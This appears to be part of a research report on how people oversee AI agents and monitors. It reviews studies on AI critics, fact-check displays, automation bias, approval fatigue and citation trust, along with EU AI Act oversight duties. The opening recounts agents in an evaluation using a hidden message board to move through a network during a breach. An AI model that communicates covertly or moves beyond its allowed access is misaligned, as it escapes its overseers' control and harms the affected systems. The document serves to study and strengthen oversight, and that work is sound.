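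People also have to act on the alert. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that responders traced it to agents using such a board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI's security team took the compromised system offline and repaired it, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

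When the monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

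## Do people judge better with a monitor's report in hand?

A responder with 30 minutes to decide whether an alert is false will probably rely heavily on the monitor's report. Researchers have tested this kind of help by having people judge AI output with and without it. It usually improves people's answers when the AI is right, but its effect when the AI is wrong depends a lot on what people see.

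### Machine critics for summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. Reviewers then looked for flaws, either alone or with eight of the model's criticisms. In model-written summaries, they found a flaw 54% of the time alone and 78% with the criticisms.

Reviewers could have reached 78% by accepting false criticisms, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The summary writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid either way (73% and 71%). So the help led to real discoveries, although reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

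McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did something similar for code with a model called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, which gave the researchers an answer key. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes on each example. They caught far fewer of these bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than even ordinary ChatGPT.

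The researchers tested teams of contractors and CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that a person had already caught. The teams wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors alone.

CriticGPT also criticised some ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". In 24% of cases, people who read the criticism agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no criticism gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have accepted a criticism because it was persuasive.

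### Showing the evidence or the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured that risk directly at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people without its help.

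The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of verdicts that agreed as its confidence. For 280 sentences, that share was 62% or lower. The AI judged only 60.5% of these correctly, while a majority vote of people got 71.3% right. Leaving the doubtful sentences to people and the rest to the AI gave overall accuracy of 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

The researchers then tried nine ways of showing the AI's work to people who were rating doubtful sentences, with about 72 participants per version. A tenth group worked alone. These results show why the choice matters:

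| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | significantly worse than with no help |

Only the version that showed search results and quotations significantly raised people's overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but people then repeated its mistakes. Showing one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" neither helped nor hurt.

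Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning raised people's accuracy by about 14 points when the AI was right, which was roughly 60% of the time, but barely changed their overall accuracy. They therefore probably lost about 21 points when the AI was wrong, since 0.6 × 14 = 0.4 × 21. At those rates, showing the verdict and reasoning is better than showing nothing only if the AI is right more than about 60% of the time. Many monitors' alerts are right much less often than that, because most alerts can be false when misbehaviour is rare. But the study tested only fact-checks, and people may respond differently to alerts.

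With the quotations, and with several people voting on each doubtful sentence, the combined system reached 91.3%. But when the researchers returned to the same pool of participants, people working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. The version with the verdict and confidence made people less accurate overall. A report that helps new reviewers may therefore hinder experienced ones.

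### Harder tasks and newer models

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to extend these gains to 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception, with more than 420 participants. On the main test, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% alone and a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers by confidence raised the score only to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying those questions.

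The researchers also gave people the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was correct. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People therefore benefited mostly by adopting correct suggestions, which is of limited use to someone checking an AI's work for errors.

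In another version, the AI split each question into smaller ones and gave people those it was unsure of. This added 25 points on a test of long documents but nothing on deception, the subject closest to a monitor's work. The researchers suggest that the smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation, when people needed to consider whether the AI in the conversation was deceiving anyone. Only about 30 questions in this part of the study concerned deception, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

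### Reading what an agent did

People who check an agent's work often have to find errors that nothing has flagged. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, obvious failures or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misinterpreted evidence of the defect.

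A clearer display doesn't necessarily make people's judgments more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of an agent that operates a computer. With an ordinary list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had serious effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that judged the display by asking users whether they liked it could easily conclude that it had improved their accuracy.

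In everyday work, people take shortcuts that can hide errors. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found developers treating test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. It also cites a study of four engineers whose engagement fell as a task went on.

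### What citations do to trust

Citations could encourage people to check an answer, but they also make it look reliable. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 among people who saw no citations, 8.10 among those who saw one and 8.17 among those who saw five.

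For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. The study found that these earned less trust than relevant citations. It has only weak evidence for the claim in its abstract that even random citations increased trust. In the paper's statistical model, having a citation added 0.39 points and making it random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.12. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, particularly because the analysis treats ten ratings by the same person as independent.

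*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised experiment on a representative US sample. Links and citations significantly increased trust in AI search, even when they were wrong or invented. People who trusted the AI more spent less time evaluating its results.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address. Answers with a checked citation had lower trust ratings. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when people checked, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to check, so people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look. Participants who looked at a random citation did not become noticeably less trusting of later answers.

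Even the relevant citations were not the chatbot's sources, because software searched Google for the finished answer and attached the top results.

### Designing a report

These experiments give some guidance on how a monitor should report, though none of them tested a provenance report like this one for the revenue question:

```
Claim        Revenue grew 20% in 2025.

Evidence     A: "2024 revenue was $40 million"    (link to passage)
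             B: "2025 revenue was $48 million"    (link to passage)
Conflict     C: "revenue grew 25% in 2025"        (link to passage)

Test         With $32 million in A, the answer changed to 50%.

Not checked  Whether A and B use the same accounting year.
             Whether other documents repeat these figures.

Verdict      Appears after the reader records a view.
```

Quotations improved accuracy in the DeepMind study, but a link alone may increase trust without improving accuracy. Each link should open at the quoted passage, because a reader who has to search a long page will probably skip the check. It should also show enough of the surrounding text for the reader to interpret the passage, since the short passages LAQuer selected often left out the subject.

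**Conflicts.** *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) identifies providing accurate, relevant sources and highlighting inconsistencies as promising ways to help people rely on a model to the right degree. Document C therefore belongs in the monitor's report even if the monitor has high confidence that the 25% figure is wrong. The paper also recommends testing such designs on users before release.

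Adding a confidence score to express doubt can make a verdict more persuasive. In the DeepMind study, when the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse if they saw its verdict with a confidence score, but not if they saw the verdict alone. This happened even though the score was fairly accurate and the researchers had explained it. Naming the specific fact that the monitor couldn't establish may work better, because the reader can look it up.

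Readers can't tell from a list of findings what the monitor did not examine. "No problem found" could mean that the monitor tested for repeated facts and found none, or that it never tested for them. The participants who missed silent defects had usually checked something, so a report should help readers see which checks remain.

People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called *anchoring*. That is a reason to show readers the evidence first and hold back the monitor's verdict until they have formed their own. This slows readers down, so a company might reserve it for consequential decisions. But someone responding to a live attack needs to know at once what the monitor suspects.

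### Whether overseeing an AI makes people worse at it

Better reports may not be enough if the work itself wears people down. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents do this in several ways:

- An agent produces more material than its user can follow and keeps asking for approval. Users stop reading what they approve, which the paper calls *approval fatigue*. Security teams know a similar problem as *alert fatigue*.
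- Users accept the agent's suggestions even when they are wrong, a tendency called *automation bias*.
- As the agent takes over the work, users lose the skills they need to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.
- Developers may then train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could produce more of it.

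The evidence for automation bias is good, and the DeepMind experiment is a clear example of the bias. The evidence for fatigue is also fairly good, though much of it is self-reported. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. We can't tell from the burnout figure how much is due to false alarms rather than other stresses of the job.

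The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation in other fields and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call the brain study initial evidence, and writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent. The DeepMind participants got better with practice, in results pooled across groups that had mostly worked with the AI's help. This counts against Mitchell and colleagues' blunt claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", though it doesn't rule out a decline over years, since the sessions lasted one to three hours and participants still had to rate every sentence themselves. Whether people lose skill may depend on how much of the judging they still do.

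Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training as a potential risk. It is plausible because, in research they cite, users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. To show that it happens with agents, researchers would need evidence that training on tired users' approvals makes agents harder to oversee.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often several steps ahead. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

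A more practical reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that nobody can review this much material without AI. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that automated flagging is more effective at scale, and the Hugging Face investigators couldn't have read their transcripts in the time they had. Mitchell and colleagues don't dispute this. Their proposals include automated checks of anything that needs no judgement, and "guardian agents" that warn when a user's attention seems to be slipping. They object to companies that add a human approver to such a system and assume this makes it safe.

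Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. They also recommend planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, their recall on those errors is 70%, although with so few cases chance could move the figure by about 20 points either way. This test at least measures whether the review works, which a count of approvals can't do. They acknowledge that the test is also workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge employees' performance.

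### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. An agent isn't classed as high-risk just because it works by itself.

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most systems, the article doesn't list what each entry must contain, so it doesn't guarantee that the log will include the retrieved documents that source tracing needs.
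- **Article 14** requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.
- **Article 26** applies to organisations that use such a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

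Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Awareness of automation bias may be the easiest of these requirements to meet on paper, since a provider can add a warning and a company can add a training course. But the DeepMind researchers warned participants in several places that the AI's verdict could be wrong and its evidence misleading, and participants who saw the verdict with its reasoning still followed it when it was wrong.
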